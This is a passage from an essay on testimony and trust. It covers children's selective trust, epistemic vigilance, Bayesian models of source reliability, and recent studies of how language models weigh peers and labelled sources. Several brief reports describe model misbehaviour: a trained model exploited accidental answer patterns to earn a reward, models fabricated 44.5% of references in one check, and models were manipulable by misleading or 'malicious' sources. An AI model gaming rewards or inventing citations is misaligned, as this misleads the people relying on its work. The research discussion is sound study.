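The three-year-olds seem to have divided speakers into those who had made a mistake and those who hadn't. When both women had made one, the children had no preference between them, and some complained that neither was any good. The four-year-olds might have been counting errors, or following two simple rules, to trust anyone who was always right and distrust anyone who was always wrong. A second experiment, with 57 children, tested these explanations by pairing a woman who was right 75% of the time with one who was right 25% of the time, so that neither rule applied. Four-year-olds still sided with the more accurate woman, although they were no more likely to pick her when asked whom they would like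 to ask. Three-year-olds again showed no reliable preference.

The younger children's policy resembles that of a newcomer who stops trusting her landlord after one error, but it is more sensible here. Adults almost never call a ball a cookie, so one such mistake is strong evidence that something is wrong with the speaker. Children don't appear to need to understand why people make mistakes in order to prefer an accurate speaker. Eighteen of them failed every question in a standard test of whether they knew that people can have false beliefs, and as a group they still favoured the woman who was always right.

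In these films both women were strangers. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, used the children's own teacher and a teacher they didn't know. At first 61 children aged three to five all tended to prefer their own teacher's names for things. Half of them then watched her get four familiar objects wrong while the stranger got them right, and the other half saw the reverse. This is how often they accepted their own teacher's new names:

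| Age | Before she got any wrong | After four wrong | Other children, after four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 61% |
| 4 | 68% | 52% | 93% |
| 5 | 79% | 15% | 88% |

Most of these figures come from only ten or eleven children, so the four-year-olds' fall from 68% to 52% could be chance, though the five-year-olds' fall can't be. The three-year-olds all named the objects correctly, so they hadn't missed the errors. Just after the films, they correctly answered 67% of the questions about who had been good at naming. A few minutes later, if the person who had been bad at it was their own teacher, they got only 27% right. They seem to have remembered her as better at naming than she had been.

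The trend with age also appears in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020), a review that pooled 51 studies of children aged three to six. When one speaker knew more and the other had more appealing social characteristics, children aged four and over consistently trusted the more knowledgeable one, but three-year-olds didn't. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, found that children still preferred the more accurate speaker a week later. By four or five, children also consider how a speaker came to be right. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, they preferred someone who had answered unaided to someone who had needed help each time.

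Nearly all these experiments make children choose between two speakers, so they measure discernment between sources and can't show how willing children are to believe people in general. Experiments with one speaker suggest that children are less discerning. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* reports on 182 children aged three and four, who would accept a name from a speaker with a bad record if nobody offered a different one. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, had an adult mislead three-year-olds about where a sticker was. The children soon learned to look in the other place when the adult put an arrow on the wrong one, but they kept believing her when she told them the wrong place.

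Reid therefore seems to have been right that trust comes early and experience then restrains it. This early trust attaches to speech in particular. Some psychologists instead think that children treat testimony as data from the beginning, and get better at judging it mainly because they know more. Sobel and Finiasz contrast this view with the view that children start out credulous in *How Children Learn From Others*, which reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and found selective learning of words even in the youngest samples.

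The experiments also illustrate Coady's fifth premise. A child can tell that a woman who calls a brush a plate is wrong because the child knows what a brush is called, and she knows that because other people told her. She couldn't have used this method to check the first people who taught her to talk. But she can later stop trusting them, just as the five-year-olds lost trust in their own teacher by judging her against words they might have learned in her classroom.

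### Epistemic vigilance

In 2010 Dan Sperber and six colleagues proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they called epistemic vigilance, for evaluating what others tell them. Some of these assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Others assess the content, mainly by comparing it with what the hearer already believes. They see vigilance as compatible with trust, as long as the trust isn't blind. Similarly, people can walk through a crowd without fear of collisions because each of them keeps a low-level watch for anyone who swerves.

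Their argument for it is evolutionary. If hearers believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them, and people would stop listening because it was no longer worthwhile. Since people still listen, hearers must have some protection. This shows only that the protection was good enough to make listening worthwhile on the whole. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites more direct evidence that the check on content is automatic. In experiments, readers slowed down at statements that contradicted what they knew, even when their task was to ignore the contradiction.

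Hugo Mercier, one of the six, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argued that people are harder to fool than almost everyone thinks, and that when vigilance goes wrong it usually rejects too much. Nazi radio propaganda worked best where antisemitism was already strong, and it seems to have backfired where it wasn't. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded from 49 field experiments that American general-election campaigns have, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people choose. People who say they believe wild rumours rarely act on them. In 2016, many Americans claimed to think that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but hardly any of them acted as people would if they believed that. The research on headlines, in which people doubted true news more than they believed false news, also fits his view.

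This case for good judgement has several problems, though. A voter whom no campaign can persuade isn't gullible, but he may not be discerning either, because he might ignore true claims as well. (Mercier does think that good arguments persuade people.) People also check claims against what they already believe, so someone with a misconception will accept falsehoods that agree with it and object to the truth, as Kubsch points out. There is also a risk of explaining away the failures. For centuries, patients let doctors bleed them. Mercier answers that bloodletting seems intuitively plausible to people in many cultures, which may well explain why the patients' vigilance failed, but it still counts as a failure.

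Vigilance brings the two philosophical camps closer together. Fricker can describe it as the monitoring that her view requires, and Reid's followers can describe it as the sense of when not to trust that comes with natural credulity. They still differ over the claims that vigilance doesn't flag. Suppose a hearer's vigilance catches 30% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Where 80% of claims are true, about 84% of those that pass are true, so trusting by default works well. Where only 40% are true, about 48% of those that pass are true, so the same policy leads her to accept more false claims than true ones. The accuracy of what she accepts depends mostly on how honest and well informed the speakers are. An anti-reductionist can insist that the hearer is entitled to trust until she learns which situation she is in, but an agent that cares about being right has a strong reason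 to find out.

### A speaker with little at stake

Kubsch argues that language models remove much of what vigilance depends on. Mercier's confidence in vigilance may be reasonable for human speakers, because a person who sounds sure risks his reputation if he keeps being wrong, and a hearer can weigh his interests and ask who told him. A language model draws on more sources than it can name, and in an ordinary chat it gives none that a reader could check. No individual speaker's reputation suffers if the answer is false. Developers also train models towards answers that people like, which tends to produce fluent and confident prose whether or not the content is right. Readers then imagine a speaker who fits the prose, and trust or distrust that imagined speaker.

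Citations only partly restore the chain from a claim back to its source, because an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model wrote without access to the literature. In those proposals, 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

That leaves the content to judge. Kubsch imagines a student asking an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI says that each bounce simply uses up energy, anyone who remembers that energy is conserved will object. The answer that gravity does negative work during the ascent, so that some of the energy dissipates, is just as wrong but sounds like physics. A student may sense that it doesn't quite fit what she knows and accept it anyway because of the wording. She would do better to keep the question open and take it to a textbook or a teacher. The argument is theoretical,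 and Kubsch says that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured disposition, especially when the AI is confidently wrong.

There is at least something behind a model's prose, because the company that sells the model has a reputation and a commercial interest. Hume's advice about interested witnesses still applies, and training on approval gives a reader a specific reason for suspicion whenever a model agrees with her. People can also trust something that has no reputation to lose. They rely on the gauge on the quay because somebody compared it with the river. The newcomer could test a model in the same way, by asking it fifty questions whose answers she can check. The results would hold only for questions of that kind and for that version of the model, which the company might replace the following month.

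## Learning a source's reliability from its record

The newcomer can judge a source by its record, such as fifty checked answers from a language model or ten from a landlord. Her trust is outcome-based if she revises it by comparing the source's reports with the truth once she knows it. Suppose she notes what the landlord says about the bridge on ten mornings, walks there each time, and finds that he was right on eight. If she starts by treating every value of his reliability r between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the formula she used for the coin of unknown bias puts the chance that his next report is right at 9/12, or 0.75. This is the mean of her updated probability distribution for r, which is proportional to r⁸(1 − r)². Statisticians call this distribution Beta(9, 3), where the two numbers are his correct and wrong reports with one added to each.

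The curve is still wide after ten reports. She can be 95% sure only that r is between about 0.48 and 0.94. If he had been right on 80 mornings out of 100, the mean would be 0.79 and the range about 0.71 to 0.87. One more wrong report would also change her estimate less, lowering it from 0.794 to 0.786 after a hundred reports, compared with 0.75 to 0.69 after ten.

The record must concern questions like the one she is about to ask. Suppose seven of the ten reports were about the ferry, all correct, and three were about the bridge, of which he got one right. The pooled estimate of 0.75 is then too low for the ferry, where his record gives 8/9, and too high for the bridge, where it gives 2/5. But splitting the record leaves her only three reports about the bridge, and the 95% range for his reliability there runs from 0.07 to 0.81. She can't tell from the tally alone how finely to divide the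 questions. If she lumps them together, she may average two quite different abilities, and if she divides them too finely, she has almost no evidence about any of them.

A single percentage can also hide how a source gets its results. A man who says "shut" every morning will be right 80% of the time in a season when the bridge is open on one morning in five. That matches the landlord's record, but she learns nothing from his reports. She would notice this if she kept two tallies, one for mornings when the bridge was open and one for mornings when it was shut.

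### Hearing a claim before checking it

The newcomer has to decide how far to believe what the landlord says about the bridge before she sees it. If she finds his claim unlikely, it seems reasonable for her to become a little more confident in the claim and trust the landlord a little less. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, 2003) gives a simple model that makes both changes at once. It treats a source as either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth.

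Suppose her credence is 0.2 that the bridge is open and 0.6 that the landlord is reliable, and she treats the two as independent. Suppose also that a randomiser would say "open" half the time. The landlord then says "open".

| Possibility | Before | Chance he says "open" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, reliable | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| Open, randomiser | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
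| Shut, reliable | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut, randomiser | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

Her credence that the bridge is open rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and her credence that he is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.375. She then walks to the bridge. If it is open, her credence that he is reliable rises to 0.375/0.5, or 0.75, which is higher than the initial 0.6. If it is shut, that credence drops to zero and stays there, because a perfect source never makes a mistake.

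That last step is a serious limitation. The model suits a thermometer that either works or is broken. A landlord who is right 80% of the time will eventually make a mistake, after which she would treat everything he says as noise. Bovens and Hartmann intended the model as an idealisation, in which middling trust represents her uncertainty about which kind of source she has.

The result also depends on how often she thinks an unreliable landlord would say "open". Suppose that when he doesn't know, he plays safe and says it only 10% of the time. A reliable landlord would say it 20% of the time, twice as often, so hearing it raises her credence that he is reliable from 0.6 to 0.75. An unlikely claim lowers trust only when an unreliable source would make it more often than a reliable one.

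Erik Olsson's model, which he developed with Staffan Angere, keeps a whole distribution over r, as the tally does. At r = 1 the source is always right, at r = 0.5 it might as well toss a coin, and at r = 0 it is always wrong. When the landlord says "open", the newcomer multiplies the height of the curve at each r by

r × P(open) + (1 − r) × P(shut)

and rescales. Suppose she starts with Beta(4, 1), which has a mean of 0.8. Her credence that the bridge is open again rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the mean of r falls only to 0.75. If she then finds the bridge shut, it falls to 0.67, and if she finds it open, it rises to 0.83. A mistake costs the landlord some trust, and he can earn it back.

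Olsson's model also allows for liars. If the mean of r is 0.3, hearing "open" lowers her credence that the bridge is open from 0.2 to about 0.1. When there are only two possible answers, a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because she can believe the opposite of what it says. With four possible answers, she would learn only that one of them is false. She may also mistake an honest source for a liar when her own opinion is wrong, and nothing will correct her if the truth stays hidden.

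### Trust and belief in human experiments

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise both beliefs in this way. Participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. Some read that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, a claim made by either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Others read instead that the best remedy was plenty to drink. In the first experiment, with 99 people, a reliable speaker raised the rating by 1.84 points on average and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 people, a reliable speaker raised it by 2.23 and an unreliable one lowered it by 1.73.

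A report from Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser should not change belief, so Collins and colleagues take the drop as support for Olsson's model. The evidence is suggestive, but "convincing" is imprecise. A person might find a claim less convincing when it comes from a drug addict without thinking that it has become less likely to be true.

To test the opposite direction, they had people rate the speaker's reliability before and after hearing the claim. Expected claims raised the rating by about half a point in both the original experiment and the repeat. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 points in the original but by only 0.2 in the repeat, too little to distinguish from zero.

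These participants saw no track record. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, gave people one, and called the task doubly Bayesian because a learner has to infer both the facts and the qualities of the source that reports them. Participants played citizens of an alien planet who had to decide, over and over, whether a green or a blue policy was better. Each time, a news station showed them five experts who each endorsed one colour. They met four stations, for 28 rounds each:

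| Station | Chance that each expert endorses blue when blue is better | When green is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% |

The biased station is the hardest to use. Suppose three of its five experts endorse blue. This happens 7% of the time when blue is better and 31% of the time when green is better, so a learner who knew these rates would put her credence in blue at 0.19, even though most of the experts endorse it. To work this out, she has to keep the same two tallies that would expose a landlord who always says "shut", one for the times when blue is better and one for the times when green is better.

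In one version of the experiment, 123 people found out the right answer after every round. They learned to follow the helpful station, give the random one less weight, and go against the opposite one's advice. With the opposite station, they began no better than chance and ended almost as accurate as with the helpful one. They did less well with the biased station. When three of its experts endorsed blue, the average participant was close to undecided, and many people seem not to have noticed the bias.

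In the other version, 111 people saw the votes of a second panel instead of the right answer. They knew that the panel's members were right 75% of the time. For the first half of their rounds with the opposite station, they did worse than chance because they believed it. By the end they were mostly ignoring it, though a final test without feedback showed a slight tendency to reverse it. On average, they showed no sign of having detected the biased station. An ideal Bayesian learner would have done almost as well with this feedback as with the right answers, so the votes contained enough information, but people had trouble using it.

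Participants started by assuming that stations were helpful. In the statistical model that Schulz and colleagues fitted to their choices, the average starting estimate of an expert's reliability was 0.60 with full feedback and 0.68 with noisy feedback. With full feedback, participants gained and lost trust about equally fast. The saying that trust is slow to build and quick to lose may apply to betrayal by a person and not to errors by an abstract symbol on a screen.

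They also distinguished trusting a source from finding it useful. The opposite station got the lowest trust ratings of the four, yet some participants said it improved their decisions. Participants' results in the game didn't correlate with their stated trust in real media, so skill at this task may play only a small part in how people choose their news.

### Epistemic Context Learning

Language models can learn to trust a source during training. In an early study, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on definitions that carried one of two tags. One tag marked definitions that fitted the rest of the training data, and the other marked definitions that didn't. The models later absorbed new definitions that carried the reliable tag more readily than those that carried the other.

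A model can also get a source's record in its prompt. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers a question after seeing the answers of several other models, its peers. The prompt also contains the questions and each peer's answers from five earlier rounds. In the simplest case there were two peers, one always right and one always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 86.5% accuracy when it could see the peers' current reasoning, compared with 64.9% when trained and tested without peers.

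Two further tests suggest that this is not learned trust, although it looks like it. In the first, the researchers switched the peers' behavior at test time, so that the one with the perfect record answered wrongly and the one that had always been wrong answered correctly. A model that relied on the record would have followed the wrong peer, and its accuracy would have collapsed. This model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. (All the Math500 percentages are multiples of 1/37, so the test may have had as few as 37 questions, and the drop may be only two of them.) The model had hardly used the history and had apparently learned to pick whichever current answer looked better.

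In the other test, both peers were wrong. Accuracy fell to 48.7%, well below what the model managed without any peers, and to 5.4% when the peers gave only their answers, without reasoning. The model had learned to rely on its peers, but not to tell which of them was reliable. The reward explains this fairly well, because one of the two peers' answers was always correct in training, and a model that could recognise it didn't need to consider the peers' past records.

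The remedy has two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a short profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because it writes the profiles before seeing the new answers, it can't base them on which answer sounds better. This helped even without training, raising Qwen 2.5-3B's score on Math500 from 56.7% to 67.6% when the peers' reasoning was shown.

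Zhou and colleagues then added a second reward. The model has to end the first stage by naming the most reliable peer, and it gets 1 if it names the right one and 0 otherwise. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B, on Math500 and on a set of programming problems:

| Training | Math500, answers only | Math500, with reasoning | LiveCode, answers only | LiveCode, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
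| One stage, reward for the answer | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, both rewards | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the answer | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, both rewards | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

The reward for naming the reliable peer made things worse in a single stage, where the model could guess the peer from the current answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the model learned to exploit accidental patterns in those answers. The scores of 100% do not necessarily show better mathematical ability, because one peer was always right and a model could get full marks by copying that peer every time.

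The main evaluation was harder, with four peers and questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. In the adversarial version, one peer argued for the correct answer and the other three argued for wrong answers with small errors hidden in their reasoning. Here is how some of the models did on MMLU-Pro in that version:

| Model | Alone | With peers but no record | With the record, in two stages |
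|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

Zhou and colleagues trained the two smallest models for the task and only prompted the others. With the record, the 4-billion-parameter model beat a model about eight times its size that had no record. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Pro got every question right when it saw the record and the peers' bare answers. But GPQA had only 40 questions, each worth 2.5 points, and the other test set had only 90, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

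The benefit was smaller when the peers were four ordinary models answering as well as they could, and Gemini 3 Flash's score on GPQA fell from 92.5% to 85.0%. The strong peer in that version was Gemini 3 Flash itself, so it had little to gain from learning which peer to trust.

When the researchers flipped the peers again, Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40 points, so with the two-stage method it did rely on the record. That reliance also makes the model easier to exploit, because a peer could answer honestly for five rounds and lie in the sixth, a risk that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Five correct reports are weak evidence of reliability, since a learner starting from a uniform prior would estimate the peer's reliability at 6/7, or 0.86.

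It is also unclear how far this counts as outcome-based trust, because the history in Zhou and colleagues' formal definition contains the earlier questions and the peers' answers but no answer key. If the prompts follow that definition, the model has to work out for itself who was right. It could do that on questions it can already answer, but the record would be least informative on subjects where the model most needs help.

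### A record and its summary

The two-stage method replaces a record with a summary, which is harmless only if the model gives the summary as much weight as the record deserves. New evidence should change the model's estimate less when the summary covers a hundred reports than when it covers ten. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this weight using coin tosses, which can be treated mathematically like a list of right and wrong reports. They showed nine open-weight models either a full sequence of tosses or a sentence giving the number of heads and tails. Then they added new tosses, usually sixteen, and measured how much the old and new evidence each influenced the model's estimate. If the old evidence has four times the influence of sixteen new tosses, it has the weight of 64 tosses.

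An ideal observer would give 64 old tosses the weight of 64 tosses, whether they were presented as a sequence or as a summary. The models gave them the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses as a sequence and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The smaller models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to the right weight than those with 8 billion.

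The models did much better when they reasoned first and wrote the counts down, giving the same 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. But they followed the written count even when it was wrong. This suggests that an agent keeping notes on its sources should write "right 8 times out of 10" rather than "usually right", and check the arithmetic.

### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

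A model often has no record of a source, only a description of it. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked three small models multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. The models moved most towards the professor's choice, but they responded to the dog almost exactly as they did to the friend. For two of the models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the option by at least seven on average, which would raise a 25% chance to about 71%.

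The researchers also told these two models how accurate the source was. Suppose a question has four options, and the source picks the correct one with probability r and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three. If option C is correct, the source picks it with probability r. If C is wrong, the source picks it with probability (1 − r)/3. So when the source picks C, its odds should be multiplied by

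3r/(1 − r).

At r = 25% this is 1, because the source is only guessing and its choice should have no effect. Below 25% it is less than 1, and the model should move away from C. Yet both models moved towards the suggested option when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%, and even when it gave 0%.

The stated accuracy had some effect on both models. Raising it from 5% to 95% should make the multiplier about 360 times larger. On average, it became about four times larger in Qwen and one and a half times larger in Gemma. Both models could move away from an option when the professor said outright that it was wrong, so they were capable of the right response. They seem not to have inferred that an option must be wrong if a source that is always wrong endorses it.

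Telling the models that the source was a malicious actor trying to mislead them didn't fully protect them either. The odds that they chose its suggestion still rose by about half. Guo and colleagues suggest that training could produce this habit of following unreliable sources. They rewarded a small network equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. The experiment doesn't show that the habit arose this way in the three models tested. Those models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

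Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger ones, in English and four Indian languages. They first asked each question plainly, then asked it again with a sentence saying that a source which is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time had chosen a certain wrong option. This is how often each model abandoned a correct answer for that option:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
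|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching often can be reasonable for these models, which answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly on their own. They shouldn't be ranked by how seldom they switched. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to a question with ten options, and a source that is right 90% of the time picks another. If the model's remaining doubt is spread evenly over the other nine options, the source's answer is about six times as likely to be correct as the model's, and the model should switch. Gemma's 58.6% may be sensible, and GPT-5.4 may switch too rarely, depending on how sure each model was. Qwen is the clearest failure, because it responded the same way to a source that is nearly always right and one that is usually wrong.

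The models answered without reasoning first, which probably made the task harder. Ravikiran and Vohra also didn't report how often a model would have switched to the same option without any hint about a source, so the smallest percentages may not reflect any effect of the hint.

An expert label can influence models more than a majority can. In the same experiment, the models abandoned a correct answer 41.1% of the time when "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, but only 12.5% of the time when "most people" had. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found a similar pattern with four other models and yes-or-no questions. When nine experts unanimously gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% when the nine were other language models. Each group was right on half the questions, so the "expert" label did not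 predict accuracy, but the models saw each question separately and could not discover this. The models started with a strong assumption that experts know more, which is usually true, and the experiment did not test whether a bad record would overturn it.

### From river forecasts to goat pens

A good record on one subject might reflect general care and honesty, or it might reflect a skill that is useless elsewhere. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far language models generalize from a record on one subject to other subjects. In a fictional village, two men forecast the river's level every week for twenty weeks. One is right 18 times and the other 10. Each then explains other events, such as a recurring fever. In some prompts they attribute the fever to conditions in the goat pens, and in others to spirits of the burial ground.

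Six models rated each claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher they rated a claim when the better forecaster made it:

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
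| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

A learner who starts with a uniform prior provides a rough standard for the river forecasts. She would estimate the two men's reliability at 19/22 and 11/22, a difference of 36 points. If the river is as likely to be high as low, her credence in their forecasts should also differ by 36 points. Sonnet and Qwen come close to this difference, but GPT-5 and Llama give the record too little weight.

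The task never reveals what made anyone ill, so there is no right answer about the causes. Guan stresses that a source's record hardly affects how much the models believe its spiritual claims. This could be partly because the models gave those claims almost no credence to begin with. But when the prompt made the models residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, their starting credence was much higher, and four of the five models that had applied the record to natural causes still applied it less to spiritual ones.

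The figures for natural causes seem at least as questionable. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the forecaster's record as much weight on the cause of a fever as on next week's river, although someone who forecasts rivers well may know nothing about goats. Llama used the record least overall and was the most cautious about extending it. In research that Guan cites, Koenig and Jaswal reported in 2011 that children don't freely extend a person's expertise to other subjects, but do extend incompetence.

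How a source explains its success also matters. In some prompts the better forecaster said that he read a marked post in the water, and in others that a river spirit told him. His record was the same, but it counted for about 5 to 18 points less on natural causes when he credited the spirit. In five of the six models it also counted for less on spiritual causes. For Haiku and Qwen, crediting an intuitive sense of the river reduced the record's influence about as much as crediting the spirit, so the drop may have come from his using a method that nobody could check. The villagers can compare his forecasts with the river every week, but they never find out what caused the fever, so he can't build up a record on that subject.

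## Judging sources when the truth is never revealed

Many questions never get a confirmed answer, including what caused the villagers' fever and most questions that come before a court. An agent judging how far to trust a source on such questions can't check the source's answers against the truth. It can try checking them against its own beliefs instead, or it can compare sources with one another.

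### The gauge that is always right

Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. In the version that Barnett gives of this case, which comes from Jonathan Vogel (2000), she can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it. She reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full", as she can see.
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.
4. She does the same on nine more days, and the gauge is right every time.
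5. So the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Something must be wrong with it, because a gauge with a broken sensor would have earned the same perfect record.

Vogel used the case against reliabilism. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives the basic form of reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a highly reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. The gauge is reliable, so it seems a reliabilist must accept step 2. Step 3 follows from the first two, and step 5 is ordinary induction. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory that allows basic knowledge, which *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup, 2012) describes as knowledge that comes from a reliable process without prior knowledge that the process is reliable. William Alston had described a similar circle in 1986, in which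 anyone who argues that the senses are reliable has to use facts learned through the senses.

One way out is to reject step 2, on the grounds that a source can't give Roxanne knowledge until she knows that it is reliable. But then she needs an earlier source for that knowledge, and needs to know that the earlier source is reliable too. Another problem is that small children seem to know that there is a dog in the room without knowing anything about the reliability of eyesight. Barnett also finds the fault early in the argument. He thinks it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. That explains well what is wrong when Roxanne has doubts about the gauge. But if never having thought about a source is enough to make it questionable, his view faces the same objection about children.

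Alston accepted circular reasoning in the case of the senses. He held that if the senses are in fact reliable, a person can come to be justified in believing so by checking them against each other, although the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts them. But a man who believes in his crystal ball can offer the same argument for it. Kallestrup also finds that recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge fail.

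Other philosophers object to step 5 because Roxanne's procedure could never have produced evidence against the gauge. This seems to me the most natural objection, but it has a problem too. If she knows on each of ten days that the gauge is right, it is hard to say why she shouldn't generalise from those ten successes as she would from any others. Another proposal is that people are entitled to trust some sources without evidence, where an entitlement is weaker than a justification. This lets Roxanne start trusting the gauge, but it doesn't show that the gauge works. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory.

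Credences at least show how much Roxanne can learn about the gauge from the ten days. Suppose the tank is equally likely to be full or empty each morning, and she thinks the gauge is right 80% of the time. When it reads "full", her credence that the tank is full becomes 0.8, so her credence that the gauge is right today is also 0.8, the same as before she looked. After ten such mornings, it is still 0.8. Her mistake was to treat step 2 as certain and then count successes. But this doesn't explain where her 0.8 came from.

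### Trust based on expectations

Roxanne would be in a better position if she remembered filling the tank last night and was 90% sure it was still full. A reading of "full" would then be some evidence that the gauge works, and "empty" would be evidence that it doesn't. Her trust is expectation-based if she revises it by comparing the gauge's readings with what she already believes. In Olsson's model, if her mean estimate of the gauge's reliability starts at 0.67 and she thinks high values are more likely than low ones, "full" raises the mean to 0.74 and "empty" lowers it to 0.55.

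A juror has to do something like this with a witness who describes a single night and will never testify again. But the method requires independent expectations, and an agent often has hardly any.

The landlord says that a flood destroyed the town's first bridge 300 years ago. Suppose the newcomer thinks a flood and a fire are equally likely, and sends 100 samples from the riverbed to a laboratory she knows nothing about. The laboratory reports that 70 came from a flood and 30 from a fire. Either there was a flood and the laboratory is right about 70% of the time, or there was a fire and it is right about 30% of the time. Both explanations fit the results equally well, so she can choose between them only by how much she trusted the laboratory beforehand.

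If she starts with the same distribution as Roxanne, which is Beta(2, 1), and k of n results point to a flood, Bayes' rule gives odds on a flood of

(k + 1) : (n − k + 1).

Here the odds are 71 to 31, a credence of about 0.70. Another 900 samples in the same proportion would leave her credence at 0.70. If she starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her credence stays at 0.5 whatever the laboratory reports.

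Suppose another newcomer assumes the laboratory is right two times out of three and never revises this. Each result for a flood doubles his odds that there was a flood, and each result for a fire halves them, so he ends up practically certain there was a flood. If the laboratory is better than chance, he will be right even if its real reliability is far from two-thirds, because his guess only has to be on the same side of one half as the real figure.

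### The simulations

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared these strategies in simulated worlds. In each run, a claim was either true or false, and an agent received ten reports on it from one source. The researchers varied both the source's real reliability and the share of claims that were true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination 1,000 times. One agent used Olsson's model, starting from a mean trust of two-thirds, while another kept its trust fixed at 0.66. They scored the agents' final credences with the Brier score.

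The two agents did about equally well when they started with a credence of 0.5. The agent that updated its trust did slightly worse when the source was better than chance. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls the results disastrous for the idea that revising trust in this way is a good strategy. Neither agent could cope with a source that was usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but an agent that begins by mildly trusting a consistent liar takes the consistency as a sign of reliability.

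The updating agent did better when it knew what share of claims were true. If 95% of claims of some kind are true, the agent has good reason to suspect a source that keeps denying them. With this knowledge, it estimated reliability fairly well when nearly all claims were true or nearly all were false. It improved most on the fixed guess when the source was usually wrong. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) similarly reports that the strategy can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in unfavorable conditions.

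Even accurate background knowledge could make the updating agent do worse than the one with fixed trust. This happened when the source was very reliable and nearly all claims had the same answer, because the updating agent relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports. A patient who reasoned this way would lose trust in an excellent doctor because the doctor diagnosed a rare disease.

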